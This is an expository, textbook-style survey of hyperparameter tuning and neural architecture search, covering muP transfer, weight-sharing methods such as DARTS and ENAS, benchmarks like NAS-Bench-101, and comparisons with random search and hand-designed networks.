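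Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, changes the settings during training. It trains, say, 20 networks at once with different settings. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of the weaker networks with those of better ones, changes the copied settings slightly, for example by raising or lowering the learning rate by 20%, and continues training. With enough machines, the search takes little longer than one training run, and it produces a schedule of settings instead of a single fixed choice. Its developers reported improvements in reinforcement learning, machine translation and image generation.

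Population-based training is greedy because it copies whichever networks are performing best at the time. Lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss immediately, so low rates can spread through the population early, even if keeping the rate high for longer would have produced a better network. Comparisons with fixed hyperparameters also don't show how much of a gain comes from the search and how much comes from using a schedule, which a person could have written.

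### Settings for models too large to tune

These methods all require enough computation for several full training runs. Even the Hyperband example uses as much as 16 full runs. For a large language model, a single run may take months on thousands of chips, so developers have to choose nearly all the settings before it starts.

Researchers can reuse hyperparameters from an earlier project. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero with Bayesian optimization and then reused the settings for its successor, AlphaZero. A more systematic approach is to tune a small version of the model and transfer the settings to the large one. This can fail with standard training because the best learning rate changes with the width of the network.

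To see why, consider a neuron that adds up $n$ inputs $x_j$, each multiplied by a weight. With an optimizer such as Adam, one step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If those changes push the sum in the same direction, the neuron's output changes by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta w_j\,x_j \;\sim\; n\,\eta$$

Doubling a network's width doubles the effect of each training step, so a learning rate that worked in a narrow network may be too high in a wide one. Maximal update parametrization (muP), developed by Greg Yang and colleagues, corrects for this. It makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the width in the layers between the input and output, and it also rescales the starting weights and the network's output. If the best rate for these layers is 0.01 at a width of 256, muP would use 0.01/16, or about 0.0006, at a width of 4,096. Someone still has to tune the small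 model, by random search or another method.

According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), hyperparameters tuned on a model with 40 million weights in the original μP experiments also worked for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives what may be the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths for a class of multi-layer networks. It defines transfer to mean that the best base learning rate $\eta_n$, before μP's rescaling, approaches a constant above zero as the width $n$ grows.

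Recent tests mostly confirm that settings transfer across widths. *μpscaling small models* (2026), which turns small trained models into wider ones, found that the best settings generally stayed the same at widths from 128 to 2,048. Transfer is less reliable when something other than width changes:

- **Training length.** *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compared runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps and found that longer runs needed a lower peak learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP helps mainly early in training unless one also adjusts the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.
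- **Depth.** In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), muP worked across widths on ImageNet but trained a much deeper model poorly. That paper proposes a rival method, and its comparison did without a search on ImageNet itself, so the change of dataset may have contributed.

Developers can instead fit a rule to the best settings for several small models. A simple rule for the learning rate is

$$\eta^* = c\,N^{-\alpha}D^{-\beta}$$

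where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the small runs. Suppose that, with the amount of data fixed, the best rate is 0.004 for 100 million weights and 0.002 for 800 million. Halving with each eightfold increase gives 0.001 for 6.4 billion. A fitted rule can cover training length as well as size, which muP alone does not, but it depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the models used to fit it.

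*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) proposes ways to measure how well settings transfer, including how much a slightly wrong setting matters as models grow. It also finds that the standard set-up transfers essentially as well as muP when only the embedding layer's learning rate is changed. This layer turns each piece of text into a list of numbers.

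## Architecture search with shared weights and how it fails

The search that produced NASNet-A trained 20,000 networks and discarded almost all of their weights. From 2018, researchers instead scored every candidate with one shared set of weights. This cut the compute for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few, and sometimes to less than one. But the scores became less reliable, because the weights a candidate uses also have to work for many other networks.

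### One network that contains all the others

Suppose a network has 12 positions and four possible operations at each. That allows about 17 million networks, all built from the same 48 operations. A single large network, the supernet, can hold the weights for all 48. To score a candidate, the search switches off the 36 operations the candidate doesn't use and runs the remaining 12 on validation photographs.

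Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, combined a supernet with the kind of controller that Zoph and Le had used. Evolved networks had inherited weights from their parents before, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) credits this method, ENAS, as the first architecture search to propose weight sharing explicitly. ENAS alternates between two phases:

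1. Keep the controller fixed and go through the training data once. For each batch, sample one architecture and update only the weights it uses.
2. Keep the shared weights fixed and train the controller for about 2,000 steps. The reward is a sampled architecture's accuracy on a batch of validation photographs.

At the end, the controller proposes several architectures, and only the one that scores best with the shared weights gets trained from scratch.

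Searching for a cell took 11.5 hours on one GPU. With cutout, the resulting network had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, against 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size. Without cutout, the error was 3.54%, against 6.77% for a random pair of cells from the same space. A single random draw is a much weaker baseline than random search, so this gap may make the search look more useful than it is.

### How well shared weights score a network

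In *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018) removed the controller. They trained the supernet first, then sampled about 20,000 architectures at random and scored each with the resulting weights. Scoring took about 15 seconds per architecture, or about 80 GPU-hours in total.

If every operation is on throughout training, the weights adjust to one another, and switching off even an unimportant operation can ruin the predictions. Bender and colleagues therefore switched off random parts of the supernet during training (path dropout), rarely at first and more often later. They dropped each of an operation's $k$ inputs with probability $r^{1/k}$, so the chance of dropping all of them was $r$ regardless of $k$. With $r = 0.05$, each input is dropped 22% of the time if the operation has two inputs and 65% of the time if it has seven.

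The rate needed careful tuning. When it was too low, most candidates got very low scores, and the highest scorers were not necessarily the best networks. When it was too high, all the scores fell between 66% and 78%.

With a good rate, the scores ranged from 30% to 90%. The same architectures reached between 92.0% and 94.5% when trained separately, so a shared-weight score is a poor estimate of a network's eventual accuracy. Bender and colleagues suggested that the supernet comes to depend on its most useful operations, so removing one does far more damage than leaving it out from the start. In support, they found that candidates scored higher when their predictions were closer to those of the supernet with nearly all its operations switched on.

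A search only needs to rank architectures correctly, and the results were better on ranking. Bender and colleagues took four architectures from each band of scores and trained them separately, and accuracy rose almost steadily with the score. But the differences near the top were small. Candidates scoring 80–85% averaged 94.1% after separate training, and those scoring 90% or more averaged 94.4%. The separate runs lasted only about 28 epochs, so they too only approximated the accuracy the architectures would reach with full training.

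They then trained ten of the 100 highest scorers for 300 epochs. At one typical size, the high scorers averaged 95.9%, against 95.6% for ten random architectures, but had about 1.6 times as many weights. Searching for small networks with high scores gave a clearer gain, reaching 96.0% with 5.0 million weights, compared with 6.7 million for the random architectures.

Path dropout made the scores good enough to separate strong candidates from weak ones, at least in this search space. But *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes a limit that path dropout can't remove. No single architecture can reach its best performance while its weights also have to work for the others. Zela, Siems and Hutter (2020), in *NAS-Bench-1Shot1*, later built a common framework for testing the parts of weight-sharing methods.

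### DARTS: mixing the operations

ENAS and one-shot search still try one architecture at a time. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice continuous, so that gradient descent could make it. In the DARTS supernet, every connection carries all the candidate operations $\mathcal{O}$ at once and outputs a weighted average of their results:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

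The numbers $\alpha_o$ are the architecture parameters, and each connection in a cell has its own set. The fraction (a softmax) turns them into shares that add up to 1. The search then repeats two updates, with $w$ standing for the ordinary weights:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha-\eta_\alpha\nabla_\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\,\alpha\big)$$
$$w \leftarrow w-\eta_w\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

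The nested problem requires fully trained weights every time $\alpha$ changes. DARTS replaces that training with a single step of size $\xi$. Setting $\xi$ to zero removes this step, which cut the search from 4 GPU-days to 1.5 but raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 2.76% to 3.00%. Keeping validation data separate mattered more. When Liu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ to the same pooled data, the error was 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the variant, which is worse than the 3.29% from the best of 24 random cells.

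After the search, each connection keeps only the operation with the largest share, and each point in the cell keeps its two strongest incoming connections. The table shows an example of one connection with three operations, using illustrative numbers. It follows a single value in the image, which is 2 when it enters the connection.

| Operation | $\alpha$ | Share | Output | Share × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
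| Skip connection | 1.0 | 41.2% | 2 | 0.82 |
| Convolution | 0.8 | 33.8% | −3 | −1.01 |
| Max pooling | 0.5 | 25.0% | 4 | 1.00 |
| Mixture | | 100% | | 0.81 |

Rounding keeps the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, so the output jumps from 0.81 to 2. All the later layers had adjusted to the mixture's output. Rounding also removes the convolution, the only one of the three operations with trainable weights. DARTS retrains the rounded network from scratch, which lets the later layers adjust to the new values but doesn't restore the convolution.

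| Search | GPU-days | Weights | Error on CIFAR-10, with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 million | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 3.3 million | 2.76% |

The figure for DARTS covers four searches with different seeds. Choosing among them took another GPU-day, and training the final network took 1.5 GPU-days more. Even so, the computation fell by a factor of several hundred, with a loss of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues searched with a stack of 8 narrow cells so that the mixture would fit into one GPU's memory, then built the final network from 20 wider cells. DARTS therefore relied on a proxy task as well as shared weights.

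### Collapse to skip connections

The good result on CIFAR-10 turned out to be fragile. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on smaller versions of its search space, which should have been easier. In one version, every connection had just two options, a convolution or a skip connection. DARTS selected skip connections almost everywhere, and the error rose to 4.85%. In another, the options were a convolution or random noise, and DARTS selected noise for five of the eight operations in its normal cell, producing a network with an error of 7.20%.

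In a search space of only 81 architectures, all trained beforehand, DARTS came close to the best one, then moved on to worse ones after about 40 epochs. The supernet's validation error did not get worse over the same period, so the optimization itself was working, and the problem would not have been visible from that error.

Zela and colleagues measured how sharply the validation loss curves as $\alpha$ changes, using the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of its matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum, moving $\alpha$ a distance $\delta$ in the most curved direction raises the loss by about

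$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$$

Rounding changes $\alpha$ a lot, so it can turn a good mixture into a bad network when the curvature is high. Across 24 architectures from one search space, the correlation between the curvature $\lambda$ and the final test error was 0.867. When a search ended at low curvature, rounding never reduced accuracy by much.

One fix stops the search when $\lambda$ starts to rise quickly and goes back to the architecture from a few epochs earlier. This lowered the average error in all 12 combinations of four search spaces and three datasets. In the space with noise, for example, the error fell from 6.95% to 4.17% on CIFAR-10. A second fix runs the search four times with different strengths of regularization and keeps the architecture with the best validation performance.

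Zela and colleagues found that the second repair also helped in the full DARTS space on CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 20.58% to 18.01%. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (2.95% against 2.91%). Liu's team had developed DARTS on CIFAR-10, and Zela and colleagues describe it as well tuned there, so people had probably already done by hand what the repair does automatically.

Stronger regularization can raise the supernet's validation error while improving the final network. Zela and colleagues tested this on disparity estimation, which means estimating depth from a pair of images. With the strongest data augmentation, the supernet's validation error rose from 4.49 to 7.45, but the final network's test error fell from 3.83 to 2.33.

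### What the architecture parameters measure

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, blamed much of the failure on the rounding rule, which assumes that a large $\alpha$ marks an important operation. To test this, they reduced a connection to one operation, trained the rest of the supernet until it converged again, and measured its accuracy. In the search space with only convolutions and skip connections, $\alpha$ was larger for the skip connection on 12 of 14 connections, but the convolution gave better accuracy on seven of the 14, so the rule chose the wrong operation on at least five.

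Wang and colleagues also explained why skip connections gain weight. In networks with many skip connections, successive layers refine the same estimate instead of each computing something new. To check that the DARTS supernet works this way, they swapped two connections in every cell after training, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%. Swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

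Let $m^*$ be the ideal estimate, $x$ the connection's input and $o(x)$ the convolution's output. If the errors of $x$ and $o(x)$ are uncorrelated, the mixture with the smallest error variance has shares in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{skip share}}{\text{convolution share}}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(o(x)-m^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(x-m^*)}$$

The input is already a blend of earlier operations, so it tends to be closer to $m^*$ than one convolution's output. If the convolution's error variance is four times the input's, the skip connection gets 80% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for a mixture, but the input was accurate only because of convolutions earlier in the cell, and rounding by the same rule removes those convolutions too.

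For each connection in turn, their repair switches off one operation at a time, keeps the one whose removal lowers validation accuracy most, and trains the supernet for five more epochs before moving to the next connection. The last column of the table is for a supernet that gave every operation an equal share throughout and never learned $\alpha$.

| Search space, CIFAR-10 | Error with DARTS | Removal test | Removal test, equal shares |
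|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS space | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| Two preselected operations per connection | 3.84% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 3.34% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

The repair improved on DARTS in every space. In the four reduced spaces, the DARTS figures match those that Zela and colleagues had published, so differences between the two teams' set-ups could explain part of the improvement. The comparison is better controlled in the original space, where Wang and colleagues also tried the same gradual rounding while still choosing by $\alpha$ and got an error of 2.85%. The extra training between choices therefore accounts for 0.15 points of the improvement there, and the removal test for the other 0.24.

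Learning $\alpha$ was the central idea of DARTS, but giving the operations equal shares worked about as well or better in every search space except the original one. The curvature explanation is also complicated by the fact that Wang and colleagues got good networks from ordinary DARTS supernets without regularizing them, so high curvature had not made the shared weights useless.

Ablations like these, which change one step and keep the others fixed, are good evidence about why DARTS fails. But they can't show whether the search is worth running, because a repaired search may still do no better than a simpler one. In Zela and colleagues' tests, random search with shared weights beat the original DARTS in nine of the 12 cases and lost in the three with noise.

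### Once-for-All: using the shared weights directly

ENAS, one-shot search and DARTS all discard the shared weights and retrain the winning architecture. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) trained a supernet whose subnetworks can be used without retraining. This is useful because the same app may have to run on a new phone and a five-year-old one, and each would normally need its own network. The supernet has five units, each with two to four layers. Each layer has three possible widths and three possible filter sizes, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ networks that share 7.7 million weights.

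Training all the networks together from the start works badly because they interfere with one another. Cai and colleagues used a method called progressive shrinking, which trains the largest network first, then gradually allows smaller filters, fewer layers and narrower layers. A small network reuses part of a large one. Its 5×5 filter, for instance, starts from the centre of a 7×7 filter, with a small learned correction. The small networks also learn to imitate the largest one's outputs. Among networks that ran at the same speed on a Pixel 1 phone, accuracy on ImageNet was 76.0% with progressive shrinking and 72.4% without it.

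An evolutionary search fits a network to a device using a table of how long each operation takes on that device and a small model that predicts accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained this model on the measured accuracy of 16,000 sub-networks. These measurements avoid the main weakness of shared-weight scores because the device will run the chosen network with the same shared weights used in the measurements.

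Training the supernet took 1,200 GPU-hours, and collecting the accuracy data took another 40. MobileNetV3-Large, an earlier phone network that scored 75.2% at the same speed, takes 180 GPU-hours to train. If MobileNetV3-Large is trained separately for each device, Once-for-All needs more computation in total for up to six devices and less for seven or more. This calculation leaves out the work of designing MobileNetV3.

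Part of its lead in accuracy probably comes from longer training. The older MobileNetV2 improved from 72.0% to 73.5% when trained for 1,200 GPU-hours instead of 150. Cai and colleagues also found that their searched architectures did worse when trained from scratch, so the architectures alone can't explain the accuracy.

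## Architecture search tested against random search

Once a search took only a few GPU-days, researchers outside Google could repeat one and compare it with random search using the same amount of computation. The first papers on weight sharing had used weak baselines. The ENAS paper compared its result with a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper used the best of 24 random architectures on CIFAR-10 and the best of eight on Penn Treebank.

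### Random search with a comparable budget

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran ASHA, the random search that stops weak runs early, in the DARTS search space. ASHA trained every architecture for at least one epoch, and at each stage promoted the best quarter to four times as many epochs, up to 300. On Penn Treebank, early stopping let it cover over 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days, the same compute the earlier baseline had used for eight. On CIFAR-10, it covered over 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days.

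| Search | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 8 or 24 architectures | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over several training runs, except the one for ENAS. Early stopping closed about four fifths of the gap between random search and DARTS on text and about half of it on photographs. The best of ten training runs of ASHA's architecture had an error of 2.85%, slightly lower than ENAS's published 2.89%, but the average of 3.03% is a better guide to the architecture's quality.

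Random search with shared weights trains a supernet as ENAS does, but picks architectures at random instead of with a controller. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar repeated this four times, trained the four winners from scratch and gave the best one a full evaluation.

This method looked as good as DARTS at first, but its results varied with the seed. A second set of seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. The table shows the best of six CIFAR-10 runs, whose errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00% and averaged 2.92%. With the settings DARTS used, the method's winners averaged 3.45% error on CIFAR-10, and several rounds of tuning lowered that to 3.03%. Li and Talwalkar chose among the four winners by test error for both DARTS and random search, which probably makes both results look slightly too good. On this evidence,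 DARTS was still a little better on photographs, but by far less than the published baselines had suggested.

Short training runs were a poor guide to final quality. Of the four architectures from the DARTS rerun, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest error after 600.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods from three leading conferences. Only six came with code for the search, and none of those six gave the random seeds, so nobody could repeat any of the 12 searches exactly. When they retrained the published ENAS architecture for text with the code provided, they could not reach its reported perplexity of 56.3. They got 58.6 when they trained it with the DARTS code.

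### How far searched cells beat an average one

Another way to test a search is to compare the architecture it finds with a single random one from the same space, which is easier to beat than random search. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran three methods ten times each with different seeds and trained every resulting architecture the same way. The third method, NAO, trains a network to predict which architectures will perform well.

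| Source of the architecture | Validation perplexity, Penn Treebank | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23% |
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79 ± 0.11% |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17% |
| One random draw | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44 ± 0.19% |

On text, DARTS and ENAS did no better than random sampling, and NAO did worse. Yu and colleagues concluded that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling, but in their own statistical tests ENAS and NAO did so on CIFAR-10 photographs, by 0.35 and 0.42 points (p-values of 0.01 or less). These gains are small for methods that took days of computation.

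Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the test to eight methods and five sets of photographs. For each combination they trained eight searched and eight random architectures from the method's own space, using the method's own training code. They measured the relative improvement

$$\mathrm{RI} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_m - \mathrm{Acc}_r}{\mathrm{Acc}_r}$$

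where $\mathrm{Acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_r$ are the average accuracies of the searched and random architectures. Because both groups share a search space and a training procedure, a good space or a clever training trick raises both averages.

The improvement was positive in 27 of the 40 combinations and negative in 13, ranging from −3.44% to +2.87%. On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight methods beat the random average. On the other four datasets, they did so in 20 of 32 cases. Developers had tuned most of these methods on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues kept those settings for the other datasets. Some methods might have done better with fresh tuning, but needing an expert to retune them for each dataset would make them less automatic than they appear.

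Training tricks improved accuracy much more than architecture search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS architectures with different combinations of tricks, including cutout, automatically chosen data augmentation, wider layers and 1,500 epochs instead of 600. The full set added over three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. With every trick, the best of the eight architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

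Architectures in the DARTS search space also differ little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Even a search that always found the best of these would gain only about half a point over an average random pick. Retraining 32 architectures with another seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which implies that chance accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214. Changing the number of cells moved some architectures by up to 18 places in a ranking of 32, which is a problem for methods such as DARTS that search with a shallow network and then build a deeper one.

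To find out why randomly chosen architectures in the space performed so well, Yang and colleagues replaced its operations with deliberately poor ones, such as plain 11×11 convolutions. Accuracy fell by only 0.18 points on average. They concluded that the structure of the cells mattered more than the operations in them.

In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019), Saining Xie and colleagues at Facebook used standard recipes for random graphs to generate the connections between layers, then turned each graph into a network in which every node does the same kind of convolution. Without any search over the graphs, their best recipe produced networks that averaged about 79% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% for a ResNet-50 that uses a similar amount of computation. The researchers still chose the recipe, its settings, the operation at each node and the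 division of the network into stages. The results suggest that many wirings work well inside a good overall design, but they leave open whether a guided search could find a much better wiring.

### Searching for data augmentation

The automatically chosen augmentation in Yang's tests was AutoAugment, which Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google Brain introduced in 2018. It used a controller like Zoph and Le's to generate a policy, which was a list of image operations, such as rotating or changing the colours, each with a probability and a strength. The reward was the validation accuracy of a small network trained with that policy. The search on CIFAR-10 took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and the policies it found beat the best earlier results on several datasets.

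A year later, several of the same researchers got similar results with almost no searching. Their method, RandAugment, picks $N$ operations at random for each image and applies them all at strength $M$, so only $N$ and $M$ need tuning, and a small grid search is enough. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both methods scored 77.6%. They also found that larger networks and datasets needed stronger augmentation, so a policy tuned on a small proxy task could be too weak for the full task.

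TrivialAugment, by Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter (2021), removed the last two settings. It applies one random operation at a random strength to each image, and it matched or beat the searched policies in most of its developers' tests. The original search helped show that mixing many operations works, but the later methods kept that benefit without its learned choices. The list of operations, which people had supplied, turned out to matter more than the policy.

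### Training every architecture in a space

In a space as large as DARTS's, nobody knows how good the best architecture is, so a search that beats random search may still have missed most of the possible gain. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *NAS-Bench-101* by making a space small enough that they could train every architecture in it. Its cells have at most seven nodes and nine connections, with a choice of three operations. Removing duplicates leaves 423,624 architectures. The team trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, which took the equivalent of over 100 years on a single TPU.

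A researcher can now simulate any search that trains its candidates separately. Whenever the search would train a candidate, the program instead looks up the result in the table and adds the recorded training time to a running total. Ying and colleagues ran each of several methods 500 times this way, which would have taken over 900 TPU-years with actual training.

Aging evolution, SMAC and BOHB did best. They overtook random search after trying about 25 architectures and reached its final accuracy in about a fifth of the time. TPE did no better than random search, although it had done well on other tuning problems. Hyperband did not give its usual speed-up, because short training runs ranked these architectures unreliably.

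Yu and colleagues used the table to find out why the weight-sharing methods had gained so little. They measured how well shared weights rank architectures using Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. For cells with seven nodes, $\tau$ was 0.195, so the shared weights put a pair in the right order only about 60% of the time. With three nodes, $\tau$ was 0.441, or about 72%. Bender's team had found a much closer match, but they trained the supernet with path dropout and checked only a sample of architectures.

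Yu and colleagues then gave ENAS and NAO the true accuracies from the table instead of shared-weight scores. Over ten runs, the rank of the best architecture that ENAS found improved from 96,939th to 4,610th. For NAO it improved from about 19,500th to 3,543rd. They reported that the chance of beating random choice rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. These figures match the formula

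$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{10}$$

with $r$ the rank of the best architecture and $N$ the size of the space. This is the chance that ten random architectures all rank worse than $r$. Ten is a low bar, though, because random search with about 120 lookups would on average find an architecture as good as NAO's best. The experiment is good evidence that shared weights were misleading the search. It does not establish that the repaired methods beat a random search with as many lookups.

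### Local search and the limits of small tables

Local search, or hill climbing, starts from a random architecture, tries every architecture that differs by one change, moves to the best and repeats until nothing nearby is better. It works when similar architectures perform similarly. Ying and colleagues found that this held in their table for architectures up to about six changes apart.

White, Nolen and Savani (2020) tested local search on NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 architectures, in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*. They compared the usual noisy scores, which use one training run per lookup, with the average of three runs.

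| Scores | Local optima | Starting points that lead to the best architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers instead of accuracies | 616 | 0.7% |

Each architecture here has 24 neighbours, and a climb took about five steps, so one climb needs 120 to 130 evaluations. Random search with that many evaluations would find the best architecture less than 1% of the time. On NAS-Bench-101, local search with averaged scores also beat evolution and Bayesian optimization when every method had 300 evaluations. With noisy scores, it performed about as well as Bayesian optimization. Averaging requires three times as much training in practice, but the comparison shows how much of the difficulty comes from noise. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) independently reported a similar result for searches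 that traded accuracy against network size.

Results from such tables may not carry over to the spaces that people search in practice:

- **Accuracy.** The best cell in NAS-Bench-101 scores 94.32% on CIFAR-10, below even the worst of Yang's 214 random DARTS cells. Ying and colleagues used smaller networks, shorter training and fewer tricks to keep the project affordable, and *DAS* (2022) notes that the space itself differs a lot from the common ones.
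- **Weight sharing.** According to *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020), weight-sharing methods can run only on parts of NAS-Bench-101.
- **Size.** Trying every neighbour takes few evaluations in a small space and many more in a large one. Ying and colleagues found that three methods kept the same order in a smaller version of their table, but the full table is less than seven times as large. The DARTS space has about $10^{18}$ architectures.

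NAS-Bench-301 addresses the size problem by training a statistical model on tens of thousands of DARTS architectures and using it to predict the accuracy of the rest. Local search did best there too once White and colleagues removed the noise. But the averaged predictions may be smoother than real training results, which would make local search easier.

### The defence of guided search

Defenders of architecture search reply that random search does well only because people had already filled the search spaces with good designs. Yu and colleagues allow for this explanation, and the narrow range of accuracies in the DARTS space supports it. The NAS-Bench-101 space also came from human designs, since its makers chose the limits so that cells like those in ResNet and Inception would fit. But if the defenders are right, most of the credit for the results belongs to the people who built the spaces.

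The defenders also expect guided search to have a larger advantage in larger or less carefully prepared spaces. The best support comes from the AutoML-Zero experiments, where good programs were extremely rare and evolution's advantage over random search grew as the problems got harder. Guided search also did better than random search in the AmoebaNet comparison, which trained every candidate separately. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports a similar advantage on a task that labels every pixel of an image, where 20 architectures from a trained controller reliably outscored 20 random ones, even after longer training. That comparison doesn't count the architectures the controller tried while learning, and random search could have used those extra trials too. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites other experiments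 in which guided search was more efficient than random search.

Together, the comparisons favour guided search when scores are reliable and good candidates are rare. Neither condition held for weight-sharing methods in the popular cell spaces, where their scores were noisy and nearly all candidates were good. The claim about larger spaces is plausible but harder to test, because a fair comparison there requires repeating compute-intensive searches many times.

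### Checklists and later practice

Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter published a checklist for architecture-search papers in 2019. They recommended that researchers release their code, compare methods using the same search space and training procedure, include random search, run ablations, repeat their experiments and report how they tuned their own method. Yang and colleagues recommended reporting results with and without training tricks, giving the average and spread of results from random architectures, and counting tuning towards the search budget. Li and Talwalkar proposed stating how much more computation random search would need to match a new method, as the organizers of the 2020 tuning competition did.

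Some later work met these standards. White, Nolen and Savani reported on their compliance with the checklist, released their code and ran every method 200 times. Tables made that many repeats practical. Other teams built more tables, covering language tasks and the speed and energy use of networks on particular devices. Researchers still use such tables. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) tests Bayesian optimization on problems that include NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201.

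The improvement is clearest for search strategies tested on existing tables of precomputed results. Researchers who propose a new search space or training procedure still have to run the repeated experiments themselves. Similar gaps have reappeared in newer areas, such as the discovery of reinforcement-learning rules.

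## Searched and hand-designed architectures compared

Comparisons with random search show how much a search method contributes, but not whether the networks it finds are better than the ones people design. Testing that requires giving both kinds of network the same training, tuning and computation. Early papers rarely did this, because a new architecture usually came with newer training settings. When later researchers made the conditions equal, hand-designed networks mostly caught up, except among small, fast networks.

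### Recurrent cells

In 2015 the LSTM was the standard recurrent network, but nobody knew whether it needed all its parts. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) used an evolutionary search over 10,000 cells to look for a better one. The search started from the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler hand-designed cell. Each new cell first had to read five symbols and repeat them, and about 1,000 passed. The researchers tested each of these with an average of 220 hyperparameter settings. A cell's score was its lowest accuracy relative to the GRU's across three tasks.

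The table shows two of the three best searched cells. The results in the last column come from larger networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The search had not used dropout.

| Cell | Arithmetic, accuracy | XML text, accuracy | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
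| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| Searched cell MUT1 | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |
| Searched cell MUT3 | 90.7% | 46.5% | 89.5 |

The searched cells did best on arithmetic and XML, but the LSTM clearly beat them on Penn Treebank. No searched cell beat both the LSTM and the GRU under all conditions, and the best ones all resembled the GRU.

Starting the LSTM's forget gate with a bias of 1, a much smaller change, helped nearly as much. The gate multiplies the cell's memory by a number between 0 and 1 at every step. With ordinary starting weights that number is about 0.5, so only 0.1% of a memory is left after ten steps. The bias raises it to about 0.73, which leaves 4.4%. This closed more than half of the LSTM's gap to the GRU on XML and put the LSTM ahead on arithmetic. Researchers had published the trick in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know it.

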